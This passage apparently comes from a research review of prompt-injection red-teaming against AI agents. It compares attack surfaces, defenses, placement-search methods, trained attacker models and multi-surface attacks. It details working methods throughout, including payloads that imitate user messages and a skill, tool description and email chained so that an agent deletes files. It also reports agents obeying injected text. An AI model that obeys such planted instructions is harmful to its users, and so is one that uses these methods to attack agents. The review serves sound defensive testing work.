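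The prediction was right 76.9% of the time, somewhat better than a fixed rule. Based on the paper's table, always choosing the tool's output would have been right in 31 of the 52 cases, or 34 if ties count. Attacks through the predicted surface succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for tool outputs alone and 46.5% for an attacker who always knew the better surface. The gain of 6.6 points over tool outputs alone is uncertain, because each model contributes four related predictions. When the researchers resampled whole models to account for this, the 95% interval ran from −1.5 to 18.2 points, which includes zero.

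Testing a model on a few attack cases was a much better way to choose which surface to attack than predicting its weak surface from other providers' models. When the researchers relied on that prediction, attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time, less than if they had used outputs throughout. When a tester ran five attack cases on both surfaces and used the results to pick one, attacks on the remaining cases succeeded 44.1% of the time.

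In a smaller experiment outside AgentDojo, the team wrote four simple scenarios, such as redirecting a payment, and ran four models five times on each. Gemini-3-Flash was again far weaker on descriptions (100% ASR against 0%), and GPT-4.1 was again weaker on outputs (100% against 50%). But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been much weaker on outputs in AgentDojo, was weaker on descriptions here (75% against 25%). Repeated runs at the least random setting tend to give the same answer, so each rate is based on little more than four scenarios. Still, the reversal suggests that which surface is weaker may depend on the harness and tasks as well as the model.

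The wording might matter as well. On a group of vulnerable models, removing one element at a time from the template, such as the urgent tone or the justification, raised the success rate of attacks through descriptions from 42.2% to between 46.7% and 58.3%. A bare instruction succeeded in 21.7% of cases. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one phrase, but all these versions use the same idea, and Sakib and colleagues say they haven't shown that the same surface would be weaker under a different kind of attack.

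*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) hints that the surface may change the verdict. In its tests, a language model steered a robot using a task description and a report of what the robot observed. The model followed a crude injection at a rate of 0.50 in the task description and 0.20 in the observations. Another payload, worded to corrupt the task, showed the opposite pattern, with a rate of 0.00 in the task description and 0.40 in the observations, where it appeared as an alert about the surroundings. Some of the paper's rates come from only five runs, so a larger experiment is still needed to test this pattern.

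### Defenses that work on one surface

A defense can also look different depending on where the tester puts the payload. Sakib and colleagues tested three AgentDojo defenses on three models in the banking setting:

| Defense | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
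| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request is the clearest case of partial protection. It cut successful attacks through outputs by more than two-fifths, but those through descriptions rose slightly, which probably reflects no effect rather than harm. Spotlighting is a weaker example because it barely helped on either surface. Both methods act on text that arrives while the agent is working, so there was little reason to expect them to affect a description the agent had already read.

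The filter stopped every attack on both surfaces by inspecting the tools' descriptions and withholding tools from the agent. It also withheld tools the agent needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from about two-thirds to about a quarter. A developer who reported only that no attacks succeeded would omit this loss, which would leave few people wanting to use the agent.

### One payload in thirty-six places

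Few outsiders can write to a tool's description. The study by Guo and colleagues is closer to their situation. It compares surfaces within the emails, files and web pages that agents read during their work. The researchers built three testbeds with ten long tasks in each:

- The coding testbed joins several programming exercises into one project and has 19 surfaces, including documentation, source code and data files.
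- The tool-use testbed joins six to eight AgentDojo tasks into one request and has 13 surfaces, such as web pages and emails.
- The workflow testbed has four surfaces: a GitHub code review, a Slack message, a Confluence wiki page and a Jira issue.

They wrote 24 attacker goals and used code to check whether attacks succeeded. Except where noted, their figures are conditional ASRs, so the uncertainty about unread outputs in the AgentDojo comparison does not apply to them.

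GPT-5.4 showed the clearest differences in the coding testbed. The table gives the model's conditional ASR for six of the seven coding goals. The first row is a tool description, which the researchers tested for comparison but did not count among the 36 surfaces.

| Surface | List all files | Add code open to SQL injection | Copy a system file | Write a biased function | Add a harmful shortcut | Delete a system file |
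|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Code files | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Data files | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

On average, GPT-5.4 followed the payload 2.6 times as often when it was in documentation (the README and TODO files) as when it was in code or data files. Programmers put instructions in READMEs, so an agent has some reason to take text there more seriously. Guo and colleagues call this pattern the trust region effect, but they note that they measured behavior, not anything like trust inside the model.

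Nearly all of the average difference comes from two goals. The order reverses for the biased function, where the attack succeeded in 10% of cases in code files and 0% in the README. A red team that had tried only that goal would have concluded that documentation was safe. One that had tested the deletion goal only in the README would have seen 0% success, although the same instruction succeeded in 67% of cases in a tool description.

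Attacks through the tool description outperformed those through every environmental surface on all six goals. The description was for the tool that runs the agent's commands, which the agent needs for almost everything, so the figures may overstate what the supplier of a minor tool could achieve. They do show that a red team can test every file in a project and still leave the agent's weakest input untested.

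The payload's position within a surface mattered less consistently. Moving it from the start to the end raised the conditional ASR from 39.5% to 51.2% for GPT-4o in tool use and from 2.3% to 5.7% for GPT-5.4 in the workflow testbed, but only from 12.6% to 13.0% in coding, a change too small to matter. Guo and colleagues describe the end as consistently more effective, and it had the highest ASR in all three testbeds. In a coding project, though, a tester with a limited budget would do better to vary the surface first.

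The researchers also checked whether surfaces differ only because agents read them at different times. They rewrote one workflow task so that GPT-5.4 read the four surfaces in each of the 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in all. The ASR ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% by reading order and from 1.4% (Jira) to 6.9% (Slack) by surface. Reading order is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between surfaces, although those differences are small in this testbed and the intervals around the four surface rates overlap.

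Task length had a larger effect. The conditional ASR averaged 23.8% in coding projects with a single exercise and 10.7% in projects with four or five. Documentation was the weakest kind of file at every length. A developer who tests every surface on long tasks could still underestimate the risk on short ones.

### Different agents, different weak points

Red teams can't derive a universal list of dangerous surfaces from these patterns. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, reviews and local files, and Gemini-3.1-Pro to shared documents and calendar entries. In coding, documentation was more dangerous than code or data for GPT-5.4, Grok-4.6 and GPT-5-mini.

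Gemini-3.1-Pro seldom opened the documentation but often obeyed the few payloads it read there, so its weakest surface depends on what is being measured. An attacker who wants the most successes would put the payload in a data file, whereas a developer studying how the model treats the text it reads would worry about documentation. The attacker's choice could change if a user began a request with "follow the setup steps in the README", which would direct the model to the documentation.

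*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) also found that the most vulnerable surface depends on the model. It studied skill packages, which bundle a skill's instructions with supporting code and other files. Attacks through the code had the highest ASR overall, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were most vulnerable to attacks through the written instructions. A company that tested only the surface with the highest overall ASR would have missed the weakest surface of both models.

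The surface doesn't always interact with the attack in this way. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) compared payloads at the end of the prompt with payloads inside a document the model had to process. Payloads in the prompt were more effective in every category, with an average ASR of 73.2% compared with 57.0%. Testing only the document would therefore have underestimated the ASR, but the ranking of these two routes didn't depend on the category of payload.

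### GPT-5.4 in both studies

Both fixed-payload studies found that GPT-5.4 resists text in AgentDojo's tool outputs. Sakib and colleagues recorded no successes in 403 cases, and Guo and colleagues measured a conditional ASR of 0.3% on the surfaces they adapted from AgentDojo. Because the studies used different templates, goals and counting methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The conditional figure also makes it less likely that Sakib and colleagues saw no successes only because the agent never called the relevant tools.

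They also show that tool descriptions are far more dangerous than tool outputs for this model, though how much more varies with the tool, the task and the goal. The ASR on descriptions ranged from 18.1% to 40.5% across AgentDojo's four settings and from 67% to 100% across the six coding goals in the table. GPT-5.4's 0% on tool outputs didn't carry over to descriptions in any of these settings or goals.

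The evidence is more mixed for inputs that an outsider can write to. A tester who used only the tool-use surfaces would have found no difference between them, since almost no attack worked. In the coding testbed, however, the same model responded differently to attacks in a README and attacks in a data file. Testing only the surfaces from one kind of work can therefore miss weak points that appear in another.

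Attack success rates may also depend on the harness. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, took attacks that had succeeded in a simple research agent and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again, and for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI the figure was 16.0%. An attack that works once can fail on a second try even in the same harness, so the change of harness may not account for the whole drop. The result is still a reason not to treat any of these rates, including those for separate surfaces, as a fixed property of the model.

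### Near-zero rates under one template

Some newer models hardly ever obeyed the fixed payload. Guo and colleagues give these conditional ASRs, averaged over the environmental surfaces in each testbed:

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
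| Grok-4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6% |

The first three rows show that a well-known kind of attack has stopped working on the best models across dozens of surfaces, which is good news for anyone who mainly faces copied templates. But a payload that fails on every surface can't show whether an agent treats two of them differently, so the surface may still matter for these models.

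In tool use, three templates each scored 0.0% against GPT-5.4, even in the placements that a trained attacker had chosen, while the trained attacker's own text succeeded in 33.3% of cases. GPT-5-mini's 0.0% attack success rate in tool use would have looked like robustness if nobody had run the other two testbeds.

The template may also suit some models better than others. As printed, it is a message addressed to GPT-4 and signed with the user's name. If the researchers sent that text unchanged to every agent, Claude and Gemini had an obvious clue that the message wasn't meant for them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which hid instructions in invisible characters, found that adding an overt command to ignore earlier instructions lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for a Claude Opus model and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for a Claude Sonnet model. A template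 full of such language would make the first two models look safer than a plainer template would.

Automated attackers can have the same bias. Gray Swan tested a model called Beam with Shade, an attacker trained against Claude models. Shade may be better at finding Claude's weaknesses than Beam's, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing Beam's results with other models'.

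A low ASR can even result from runs that end early. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to judge their test transcripts, and it counted only 3.2% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as successful, the lowest rate of 19 models. A spending limit had cut many of the Sonnet runs short, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as robustness. Checks for concrete traces of an attack, such as a modified credential, gave a rate of 11.4%.

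For the Claude models, the evidence is stronger than results from one template, and a badly chosen template could not easily explain all of it. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser environments. Among attacks that the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic later reported that Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injections, and that these gains extended across coding, computer use and browsing. Opus 5's 2.0% on Gray Swan's general test was down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

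None of these results covers every input, though. Guo and colleagues report tool-description results only for GPT-5.4, so the near-zero rows don't cover attacks by a hostile supplier. The results also leave out memory. In *Bad Memory* (2026), attacks planted in the files an agent carries between sessions succeeded 18.3% of the time on average against Claude Opus 4.7. That average combines nine measurements of 0% with three of 70% or 80%, each based on ten trials. In one case the model recognized a planted rule that favored a brand and refused to follow it, but left the user to delete it, so the rule stayed in the file for later sessions. GPT-5.2 had an ASR of 0% on another attack without identifying the payload as malicious.

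Opus 5 may do better on memory than Opus 4.7 did, and it may do equally well on tool descriptions. A tester can't find out by sending more copies of a template that fails on every surface. To compare the surfaces, the tester needs a payload that works on at least one of them, and for the strongest models will probably have to search for it.

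## How to search over surfaces and placements

To compare surfaces on a strong model, a tester has to search for a working payload and a good placement together. A complete search would optimize a payload for every placement and every combination of placements. No red team can finish that for an agent with a dozen surfaces, so testers narrow the search and may exclude the only placement that would have worked.

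A practical search has seven steps. The tester lists the agent's surfaces, keeps those the attacker can write to, logs which of them the agent reads in runs without an attack, chooses positions within each, orders the resulting placements, optimizes the payload, and tries combinations. Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each carry out several of these steps. So does *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), an automated system that attacks web-browsing agents.

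### Making the list

The list should include everything the harness sends to the model. Syros and colleagues capture this by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that records each request to the model and each reply. This works even when the agent's code is secret. A tester who writes the list from memory will probably remember email but may forget the transfer memo. Images are also easy to miss, and a list of text inputs alone would leave them out. In one attack that Chen and colleagues simulated, hidden text in a picture led the agent to send saved Wi-Fi passwords to the attacker.

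Next, the tester removes the surfaces that the attacker can't write to. MUZZLE's attacker has an ordinary user account and can post comments or send messages, but can't change the site's own code. Chen and colleagues enforce similar limits in software by giving each simulated service fixed entry points. If a tester skips this step, the final success rate may combine attacks open to any stranger with attacks that require control of a supplier, making it unclear how exposed the agent is to each.

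A tester can also remove too many surfaces from the list. For example, memory belongs on the list of surfaces a stranger can reach, because the assistant may save text there from a stranger's email.

The clean runs show which surfaces the agent reads. Guo and colleagues ran each coding task three times without an attack and kept only the files that the agent opened every time. For tool use, they collected the surfaces along the correct sequence of tool calls. Keeping only files opened every time suits their experiment, which compares how agents treat text they have read, but a red team that did the same could miss weaknesses. A file that the agent opens in half its runs has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of staying on the list, yet text planted there would reach the agent half the time.

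A red team would do better to record how often the agent reads each surface and test the rarely read ones later. It should keep even the surfaces that the agent never opens in clean runs, because an attack can send the agent to them. In Chen and colleagues' simulated theft of a deposit, a planted calendar note told the agent to work through a to-do list in a shared document. Without the note, the agent might never have opened that document.

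Without a log of what the agent read, a tester can't tell an unread payload from one that the agent resisted. In MUZZLE's tests on a web forum, new posts sank down the feed so quickly that the agent never saw them, but it did see replies to existing posts. A tester who only started new threads would have concluded that forum text was harmless.

Skill files need two entries in the log, one for the header and one for the body, because an agent system loads every installed skill's header but reads the body only when the task calls for that skill (*SkillJect*, 2026).

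### Choosing positions

The end of each surface had the highest attack success rate (ASR) in all three testbeds that Guo and colleagues built, so a tester who tried only that position would have given up little attack success on average. They also cite EIA, an earlier paper on web agent attacks, which compared positions within a single page.

Position can matter much more inside a skill file. The June 2026 version of *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026), which had a different title, presented POISE, an attack that chooses where in the file to put its instruction. With GPT-5.2 running in Codex, POISE succeeded in 89.3% of cases on one benchmark, 28.0 percentage points more than the same kind of attack at a random position in the file's main text, but only 2.6 points more than an attack confined to the header. A tester who tried only one random position in the main text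 would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Attacks in the main text were also harder to spot, because genuine skills contain many commands that look risky. Scanners based on language models wrongly flagged 74.6% of clean skills on average, and POISE caused a new high-risk alert in only 5.6% of the files it altered. A tester who compares positions by success rate alone would miss this difference in detectability.

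A payload's position also affects whether the model receives all of it. MUZZLE checks this by putting a short placeholder in the chosen part of a page, running the agent again, and finding where the placeholder appears in the request to the model. If the agent's software cuts off long comments, the tester learns this before attributing a failed attack to the payload's wording.

### Which placements to try first

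A tester who can't afford every placement needs an order. Let ℓᵢ be the i-th placement that the tester tries in case j. The success rate after B tries is then

ASR(B) = (1/N) · Σⱼ max₍ᵢ ≤ B₎ y(j, ℓᵢ),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A good order raises this rate when B is small.

Guo and colleagues compare four ways to choose, using one fixed payload:

- Random order uses no information about the agent and serves as the baseline.
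- The fixed ranking sorts surfaces by their average success rate in earlier attacks on the same model. It tries the end of each surface before the middle and the start, and uses the same order for every case.
- The prompted model, GPT-5.4, reads about each case and ranks the placements for it.
- The best placement in hindsight comes from attacking every placement and then picking a successful one for each case. It isn't a strategy that an attacker could use in advance, but it shows the most that any order could achieve with that payload.

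With one try in the tool-use testbed, the fixed ranking succeeded in 53% of cases and the prompted model in 42%. The prompted model did better in the workflow testbed at some budgets, and the two were about equal in coding. Prompting a capable model to choose where to attack therefore does not replace data on where attacks have worked.

In tool use with GPT-4o, attacks had the highest average success rate through web pages, followed by local files, reviews, calendar entries, transfer memos, shared documents and email. Google's published test of its own assistant used only email. A team that did the same with GPT-4o would have tested only the surface with the lowest average success rate.

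The order below the top depends on the attacker's goal, as GPT-4o's conditional ASRs show:

| Surface | Office goals | Slack goals | Banking goals | Travel goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and reviews | 64% | 62% | 55% | 61% |
| Local files and transfer memos | 48% | 38% | 46% | 43% |
| Calendar entries | 49% | 40% | 42% | 37% |
| Emails | 26% | 32% | 36% | 19% |
| Shared documents | 50% | 25% | 13% | 28% |

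Web pages and reviews rank first for all four groups of goals, so a tester using a fixed ranking would start with the right surfaces. But shared documents rank second for office goals and last for banking goals. A tester who tried only the top few surfaces in the overall ranking would miss how well office attacks work through shared documents.

A red team also has to rank the surfaces by testing the agent itself, because in Sakib and colleagues' tests, results from other providers' models were a poor guide to which surface was weak in a given model. The team can make a few attempts on every surface and then concentrate on those that look weak.

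MUZZLE has no earlier attack data, so it uses a language model to rank the page elements that appeared in the clean run. The ranking is based on how visible each element is to the agent, what privileges an attacker needs to change it, and how much text it can hold. Syros and colleagues tested this ranking on one goal, adding an unauthorized collaborator to a software project, with five runs for each method. Attacks through random page elements or the title of an issue (a discussion thread about the project) never succeeded. Two of the five runs that used the ranked element and an optimized payload succeeded fully.

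That result supports the filtering more than the ranking. Random choice usually failed because it picked elements the attacker couldn't modify, and the title failed because every payload exceeded its character limit. A tester who removed such elements without ranking the rest might have done as well. The ranking also isn't fully stable. Syros and colleagues report that it consistently placed an issue's comments and body above its title in this test, but their example from another run scores the title 0.9 and the comments 0.8.

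Ordering helps most when the agent is weak, because the tester can find a successful attack early and stop. It helps less when a developer wants evidence that an agent is robust, because the weak spot may be at the bottom of the list, so the tester has to keep going after attacks fail at the top.

### Training an attacker to choose both

Once the tester has a placement, a payload written for that context will usually do better than a template. MUZZLE saves the exact request in which the placeholder first appeared, replaces the placeholder with a candidate payload, and queries the model for its next step. It then runs the whole agent only with payloads that seem to divert the model. A tester who develops payloads in an empty chat window could miss one that works only within the surrounding text, or keep one that fails there.

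Some systems adapt the payload but not the surface. *AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) always attacks through tool outputs. When an attack fails, a language model reads the agent's reasoning to find out why, and the system revises the attack's wording. It also looks for a harmful tool call that resembles the user's task, because agents often reject calls that seem unrelated. On commercial models, AdapTools roughly doubled the success rate of the best earlier attack, but it can't reveal a weakness in tool descriptions because it searches only tool outputs.

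Guo and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to choose both the wording and the placement of payloads attacking GPT-4o in the tool-use testbed. After learning the required format from examples, the attacker went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, the software ignored the attacker's choice of placement and put each payload at the end of the highest-ranked available surface, so the attacker mainly learned wording. In the second, the software used the attacker's placement, so the attacker could learn both.

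The reward in both stages was

r = F · (1 + λ₁A + λ₂AU + λ₃J).

F is 1 if the attack has a valid format and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and U, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the user's own task the agent completes. The product AU rewards attacks that leave the user's task intact and so are harder to notice. J is a language model's score for qualities such as clarity and an authoritative tone. The λ values set the weight of each part.

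The table gives the ASR with no weight on J. The first two rows use a fixed template without any training.

| Wording | Placement | New goals | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Random surface | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Template | Fixed ranking | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Learned in stage one | Attacker's choice, before placement training | 37.0% | 75.7% |
| Learned in stage one | Fixed ranking | 62.7% | 81.8% |
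| Learned together with placement, without stage one | Attacker's choice | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| Learned in both stages | Attacker's choice | 59.1% | 80.3% |

On goals that the attacker hadn't seen in training, moving the template from a random surface to the ranked one added 9.1 percentage points, and replacing the template with learned wording added another 28.0. On new tasks, changing the surface added 38.3 points and changing the wording added only 4.7. Neither wording nor placement always matters more. The ranking may have worked better on new tasks because it came from attacks with the same goals, and a surface's weakness depends partly on the goal.

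The 77.1% is well above the 53% that the same ranking achieved in the comparison of orders, which also used new tasks. The reason for the gap is unclear, so the differences within each experiment are more reliable than the absolute figures.

A poor placement can make a good payload look weak. On new goals, the stage-one attacker's wording succeeded in 62.7% of cases at the ranked placement, but in only 37.0% when the attacker chose the placement, which it had not been trained to do. The lower rate is barely better than that of a template at the ranked placement.

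Placement training recovered most of this loss, but it seldom beat the fixed ranking. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with four weights on J, for a total of eight comparisons. The ranking did better in five, trained placement did better in two, and one was a tie. Many of these differences are small, and the test sets contain only 30 task-goal combinations for new goals and 24 for new tasks. For a red team with data from a short trial, a ranking looks like a sensible alternative to training a placement model.

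Training settings can matter more than the choice of method. The two-stage attacker's ASR on new tasks ranged from 23.4% to 83.3%, depending on the weight given to J. A developer who ran only the weakest version could have concluded that the agent was robust when the attacker was just badly trained.

The two-stage version of the attacker succeeded in 33.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 without further training, while templates never succeeded. The agent read the payload in every case and still completed 88.9% of the users' tasks, the same share as without an attack. The successful text imitated a new message from the user and repeated the real request, so the attacker's goal looked like another step in the task.

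When every template scores zero on a model, testers can train an attacker on a weaker model, find a payload that also works on the stronger one, and then move that payload between surfaces. The transfer test shows the value of the wording, but not which of GPT-5.4's surfaces is weakest for that payload.

### Letting feedback choose the surface

An attacker can also change surfaces during the search. After each failed attack, MUZZLE uses a language model to check whether the whole payload reached the agent's model. If it did, MUZZLE rewrites the payload. Otherwise, it moves to the next page element. In the main set of 55 runs on a GPT-4o agent, 9 attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 18 after up to five more rounds. One attack began on a marketplace site and deleted a table from a separate business database. It first succeeded in the third round, so a tester who stopped after one attempt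 would have missed it.

Syros and colleagues describe their results as 44 distinct attacks. These are 44 successful runs out of 100, calculated from their tables, and some share the same site and goal. The count therefore reflects how often the search succeeded more than how many separate weaknesses it found.

DTap, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, searches a wider range of surfaces. Its attacking agent can write to:

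- the user's prompt, when the user is the attacker;
- tool descriptions;
- the header or main text of a skill;
- data in the simulated environment, such as emails, invitations and reviews.

The attacker can add text before or after the existing text, or replace all of it, and can plant several pieces of text in sequence. It draws on a library of more than 200 attack strategies and a memory of earlier successes and failures. It explores widely at first, then relies more on methods that have worked.

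After each attempt, DTap uses code to check whether the harmful action happened, for instance whether money left the account. Reading only the agent's reply can mislead a tester, because agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits often carried out a harmful call and refused afterwards. If the attack fails, a language model reads the record and suggests a change. For example, DTap may move the attack to a tool description if the agent never opened a planted email, or disguise the wording if the agent read the payload and rejected it.

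The ten-round search ran against a surrogate, such as an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues then chose among the successful attacks by hand and replayed the selected ones on eight other agents. The resulting benchmark has 1,998 attacks by third parties, 1,878 attacks by users, and 2,806 ordinary tasks.

| Agent | Third-party ASR | User ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
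| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

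When Chen and colleagues gave agents the malicious goals directly, almost all refused, so the attacks made a large difference. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but in their own figures OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 is more robust against third parties. Third parties had a fairly low success rate against GPT-OSS-120B, partly because it was unable to finish tasks. The rates also vary widely by type of work. Third parties succeeded against Claude Code in none of the research cases but in 56.0% of the coding cases.

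These figures don't measure each agent's worst case. Of the selected attacks that succeeded against the surrogate, 40.0% also succeeded against GPT-5.4. An attacker who spent the ten rounds on GPT-5.4 itself could have abandoned the failures and looked for other surfaces. But the benchmark leaves out attacks that failed against the surrogate, so 40.0% isn't the success rate across all the goals an attacker might have.

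The choice of surrogate also complicates comparisons between harnesses. With GPT-5.2 as the model, third-party attacks succeeded in 46.7% of cases in OpenAI's kit and 35.6% in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to harness design. But they tuned their attacks on an agent in OpenAI's kit, and some may have failed in OpenClaw only because it presents text differently. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to repeat the search on OpenClaw.

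Chen and colleagues also report that attacks through skills and tools consistently did better than attacks through the environment. Against GPT-5.4, for example, skill attacks succeeded in 83.3% of cases and environment attacks in 22.2%. The table gives the full results for two other agents, except for a mixed category of other attacks.

| Route | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro |
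|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 31.7% | 48.2% |
| Tool | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Skill | 27.8% | 83.3% |
| Environment | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Skill and tool | 43.6% | 64.1% |
| Environment and tool | 32.1% | 65.0% |

A red team that attacked only emails and web pages would have missed the most successful routes into both agents. But the attacks in each row have different payloads and goals, so this isn't a controlled comparison like those that move the same text between surfaces. The skill row may also be based on few cases, because its two rates match 5 and 15 successes out of 18, though a larger group could give the same percentages.

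Building the platform took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus about $120,000 in API credits to generate attacks and prepare data. That is about 2.4 hours and $18 for each of the 6,682 tasks. Other testers don't have to repeat this work because the platform is open source, but they do have to run a new search if they want attacks tuned to their own agent.

### Trying combinations

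A tester who attacks one surface at a time will miss attacks whose parts do nothing alone. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated attacks, a skill contained a destructive command, a tool description included an instruction to use that skill when the agent saw a certain word, and an email contained the word. The agent then deleted the user's files. The email looks harmless, and someone testing each surface separately might find nothing.

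The skill package in the August 2026 version of Hao and colleagues' paper spreads an attack more subtly. The skill's description introduces a useful helper program, the main text explains how to call it, and a separate file that the helper loads carries out the harmful action. In 41.3% to 88.8% of cases across four agents and two benchmarks, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's action in at least one of two tries. The attack succeeded less often when the description didn't mention the helper, when the instructions for using it were removed, or when the harmful code was moved into the helper itself. A tester who changed only the main text would have seen a weaker attack.

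Combined attacks don't always succeed more often in published results. Against Google's agent, DTap's skill attacks succeeded in 83.3% of cases, while its attacks through both skills and tools succeeded in 64.1%. The two groups contain different attacks, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the extra surface protected the agent. On the same cases, the combined ASR can't be lower than the any-surface ASR.

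The number of combinations grows too fast for a red team to try them all. Twelve surfaces form 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations of any size. With three possible positions on each surface, the total is almost 17 million (4¹² − 1), even if the wording of the payload stays the same.

Testers can use the log from the clean runs to choose where to start. If the payment assistant often moves from a calendar entry to a shared document, the tester can put a harmless-looking instruction in the calendar entry and the payload in the document. If the assistant checks a new bank account number against a second source, the tester can plant the same false number in both. Memory is worth testing across two sessions, since text saved in one can combine with an email in the next. This selection still leaves most combinations untested, but it includes those that match how the agent usually works.

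## What exhaustive testing costs and what a failed attack proves

No red team can test every combination of placements, but it may be able to search each placement separately, depending on the size of the testbed and how many tries each placement gets. If the search finds no successful attack, the team must still decide what it can claim from that result.

### The bill for one testbed

The tool-use testbed that Guo and colleagues built has 10 user tasks and 12 attacker goals, which make 120 attack cases. It has 13 surfaces with three positions in each. Trying one payload once in every placement for every case therefore takes at most

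10 × 12 × 13 × 3 = 4,680 runs.

That is a static test, and an adaptive one needs many tries per placement. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that reruns the agent with the instructions in the outside text weakened, and blocks any tool call that disappears in the rerun. They allowed an automated attacker 200 tries per case, but because the search was expensive, they ran it on only 61 sampled AgentDojo cases. Allowing 200 tries at every placement in Guo and colleagues' testbed would take 936,000 runs for one model.

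He and colleagues also report that an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 11,924 input tokens and 811 output tokens on an attacked AgentDojo task. At assumed round prices of $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which are not any provider's list prices, a run costs about two cents. Guo and colleagues' tasks each chain six to eight AgentDojo tasks, so a run might use seven times as many tokens and cost 14 cents. It could cost more, because an agent sends its growing context back to the model at every step.

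| Plan | Runs | At 2 cents | At 14 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payload, once in every placement | 4,680 | $94 | $660 |
| 200 tries in every placement | 936,000 | $19,000 | $131,000 |
| 200 tries on every pair of surfaces, one position in each | 1,872,000 | $38,000 | $263,000 |

The last row covers the 78 possible pairs of 13 surfaces. No row includes the cost of the model that writes the attacks, or any attacks through tool descriptions, skills or memory.

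Runs also take time, averaging 11.5 seconds each in the AttriGuard tests. If tasks were seven times as long, 936,000 runs would take about 870 days one after another, or nine days with a hundred running at once.

A large developer could afford the $131,000, which is close to the $120,000 that DTap's builders spent on API credits. But each new model, harness or filter can change the results, so the developer would have to pay again after every major update.

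Testing a weak agent takes much less work, because the attacker can stop at the first success. In the AttriGuard tests, the median successful search took between 4.5 and 65 tries, depending on the defense and model. The attacker has to run the full search only when the agent keeps resisting.

The cost of human attackers is harder to estimate. Nasr and colleagues' competition offered an average of $500 in prizes per challenge. At that rate, one challenge for each of the 156 combinations of 13 surfaces and 12 goals would need $78,000 in prizes, not counting staff or computing.

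### A cheaper plan and its weak point

A tester can save most of this money by working in two stages. The first sweep tries one payload once in every placement, for 4,680 runs. The second stage gives each of the 120 cases 200 tries on each of its two weakest surfaces, for another 48,000. The total of 52,680 runs is under 6% of the full search and costs about $7,400 at 14 cents a run.

The plan relies on the sweep to find the weak surfaces, but against strong models the sweep may find none. Guo and colleagues' fixed payload had a 0.0% success rate in this testbed against four of their eight models, so the tester would have to choose two surfaces at random for each case. Against GPT-5.4, the success rate was 0.3%, or about 14 successes in 4,680 runs, so at least 106 of the 120 cases would have none.

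Even against a weaker model, a sweep runs each case only three times on each surface. If an attack works 40% of the time on some surface, all three runs will fail 22% of the time. Pooling the cases gives up to 360 runs per surface, enough to rank the surfaces reliably overall, but it hides surfaces that are weak only for certain goals.

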